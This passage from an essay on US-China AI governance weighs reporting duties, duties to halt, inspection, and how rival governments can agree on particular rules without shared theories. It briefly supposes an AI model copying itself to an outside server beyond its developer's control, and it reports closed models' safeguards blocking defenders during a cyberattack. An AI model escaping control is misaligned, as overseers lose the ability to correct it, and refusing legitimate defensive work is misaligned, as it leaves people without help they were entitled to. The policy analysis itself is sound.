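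Such disputes depend less on political values than disputes about "misuse" do, and auditors could settle many of them from a developer's records. Without those records, foreigners could learn little, because satellite photographs show the size of a data centre but not whether its chips are training one model or answering customers' questions. A duty to report would be easier to accept than a limit, since a developer could comply and continue its work. Either rule would need regular revision as algorithms improved.

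#### Halting dangerous development

Governments could agree on every value behind a duty to halt and still apply the duty differently because they disagree about the facts. ABC News reports that one safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" over the next decade at 10%, and that analysts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. Suppose two governments each promise to stop frontier development whenever they estimate this risk at more than one in a thousand. A government that accepted the researcher's estimate would have to stop at once, while one that estimated the risk at one in a million could continue without misreading the rule or caring less about human survival.

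A government could also pretend to believe the lower figure. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and a government with that outlook has a strong motive to judge its own projects safe. It might argue that falling behind is the real danger, so the duty to halt applies only to its rival.

Companies have shown that slowing down is possible. Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, though he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. According to Roytburg, Sam Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed development before and would do so again. But each company decided for itself when to slow down and by how much. A duty between governments would be much weaker if each government could do the same.

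Drafters could replace "dangerous" with a trigger that engineers can observe. They might require a developer to stop running any model that copied itself to an outside computer, until engineers had found every copy. Both governments could accept that rule without agreeing on the odds of extinction, but it would cover only dangers the drafters had thought of. Drafters would also need to define "halt" carefully, since a developer could stop training a model but keep using it to design the next one.

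#### Inspection

Inspection would help settle disputes about the other commitments, because someone outside the accused government could look at the evidence. The parties would first have to decide which sites count, whether inspectors may read code and records, and what a government may withhold as secret. A refusal would then be ambiguous, because a laboratory might turn inspectors away if it was breaking the rules or if it feared they would steal its model.

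*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that international limits on AI in nuclear systems are unlikely because verification would remain daunting "even with highly intrusive inspections". Inspectors can count missile launchers, but a program that recommends a launch may differ by only a few lines from one that orders it, and someone could change those lines after the inspectors leave.

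Amodei wanted governments to start with narrow agreements, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and only then build a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alerts. That was probably easier, since a government can send a warning without letting others inspect its laboratories. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in EconoTimes, suggests that the two countries might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. These could build some trust but would not expose a government determined to cheat.

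### Agreeing without shared reasons

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) describes how people who disagree about basic values can still settle a case. They reach what he calls an incompletely theorized agreement, accepting a conclusion without agreeing on a complete theory that explains it. For example, they may all want to protect an endangered species, some out of duty to nature and others because the species might yield a medicine.

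Sunstein finds such agreements at three levels:

- People may share a broad principle and dispute what it implies. They all think murder is wrong but disagree about abortion.
- They may share a principle of middling generality, such as a ban on racial discrimination, and disagree about both the theory behind it and the cases under it.
- They may agree on a particular result and a modest rule that explains it. Drivers can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without a theory of punishment.

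"AI must stay under human control" is an agreement on a broad principle. A rule that an official must telephone a named office within an hour of a certain event would be an agreement on particulars. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) is mainly interested in agreement on particulars, and he contrasts this with John Rawls's interest in how people who disagree about particulars can agree on abstractions. He adds that when people get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Negotiators who could not define a "serious incident" could do this by listing five events that both governments would want to hear about.

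His example of a commission on criminal sentencing shows how this can work. Its seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by what offenders deserved, and they had no evidence linking fine differences in punishment to the prevention of crime. They produced usable guidelines without deciding what punishment is for, by relying mainly on the average sentences judges had given and explaining particular departures from them.

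This approach helps rival governments. Sunstein says that when judges avoid grand theories, the losing side loses "a decision, but not the world". A Chinese government could accept a reporting deadline without conceding that its political system was illegitimate, and an American government could accept one without endorsing party rule. Such rules also let people change their minds as they learn more, which suits a technology that changes every few months.

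But American judges work within a system that can enforce their decisions. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, says that abstract agreements are crucial to making constitutions and that agreements on particular doctrines and practices are crucial to life under them. Courts gradually turn abstract agreements into particular ones. The United States and China have no court that both would obey on AI, so each would decide for itself how to apply an abstract promise.

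A standing group of officials could do a little of what courts do. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular talks modelled partly on the two countries' existing agreement on military encounters at sea. They think such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both governments benefit. The officials could discuss past incidents and record which ones both sides thought reportable. This resembles how lawyers reason by analogy in Sunstein's account. They take a settled case, find a modest principle that explains it, and ask whether the new case is similar in the relevant respects.

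### When the reasons matter again

Officials who reason by analogy still need some idea of why the settled case was decided as it was. Suppose both governments agree that a model copying itself to a foreign server was a reportable incident. A month later, a model copies itself to a server in its own country, and its developer cannot delete the copy. This second case is reportable if the first was reportable because the developer lost control, but not if it was reportable because the model crossed a border. Sunstein accepts that inadequate low-level reasoning can push people back towards theory, and that agreement on a rule doesn't make the rule a good one.

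The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face led to a real case of this kind. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his team had tried to defend it with closed American models, but that the models' safeguards had blocked them. Roytburg reports that the team used an open Chinese model instead. A treaty that banned AI assistance with hacking could create the same problem, since defenders often need the same knowledge as attackers. To write an exception, the parties would have to explain what the ban is for, and one of them might want the ban to cover more than break-ins.

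Parties that support the same ban for different reasons can also stop agreeing on it. For example, one government might forbid machines to launch nuclear weapons because machines make mistakes, and another because only the ruler may give the order. If someone then built a system that made fewer mistakes than human officers, the first government might relax its ban, while the second would have no reason to.

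Vague terms also help governments that want to repress people. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent described a planned protocol with China to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Both governments would presumably apply that term to a gang building a biological weapon. But after Resolution 1373, governments used the word "terrorism" against journalists and campaigners, and they could use "bad actors" the same way. A list of forbidden acts would be safer than a description of forbidden people, particularly if the protocol also led the two governments to share information about users.

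If "dangerous" has no agreed meaning, a government that wants to break its promise can continue a risky project and claim to be complying. Its rival may suspect this and do the same. Precise terms make that claim harder to defend, but governments may still be tempted to cheat, and a precise limit encourages engineers to design projects that stay just inside it. A sensible draft would probably state the shared purpose in general terms, ban specific acts, and set a date for revising the list of banned acts.

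Leibo and colleagues list several reasons why people follow rules they dislike, which help show how much any draft can achieve: they accept the process that produced the rule, someone forces them, the rule suits them, or they are used to it. The first two are weak between nuclear powers with no common court, which leaves self-interest and habit. Self-interest supports the ban on machines launching nuclear weapons, and regular use could make incident notification a habit. Neither supports a duty to halt yet, since it would require a government to give up an advantage when it most wanted to keep it.

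### Marching together for a while

Walzer's marchers in Prague carried signs with abstract words, but they were asking for particular things, such as an end to arbitrary arrests. They were therefore closer to Sunstein's agreements on particulars than it appears from their signs. Outsiders who join such a march later return to their own parades, and Walzer says the moral minimum "warrants our separation" as well as explaining how people come together.

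Applied to AI, which Walzer does not discuss, this would mean that governments owe each other the shared bans and need not settle the rest first. The democratic government in the invented example could condemn its rival for jailing critics and still keep their agreement on nuclear weapons. Bessent similarly said that the military understanding of November 2026 had "nothing to do with competition", as Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*. The two countries could therefore keep it while they competed in everything else.

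The image fits AI less well in other respects. Western sympathisers who marched in spirit with Prague risked nothing, and they could stop once the regime had fallen. When two governments promise to restrain AI, each suspects the other above all of breaking the promise, and each gives something up by keeping it. They also cannot stop when the crisis is over, because a ban on machines launching nuclear weapons has to hold every day afterwards, even when the two governments are not speaking.
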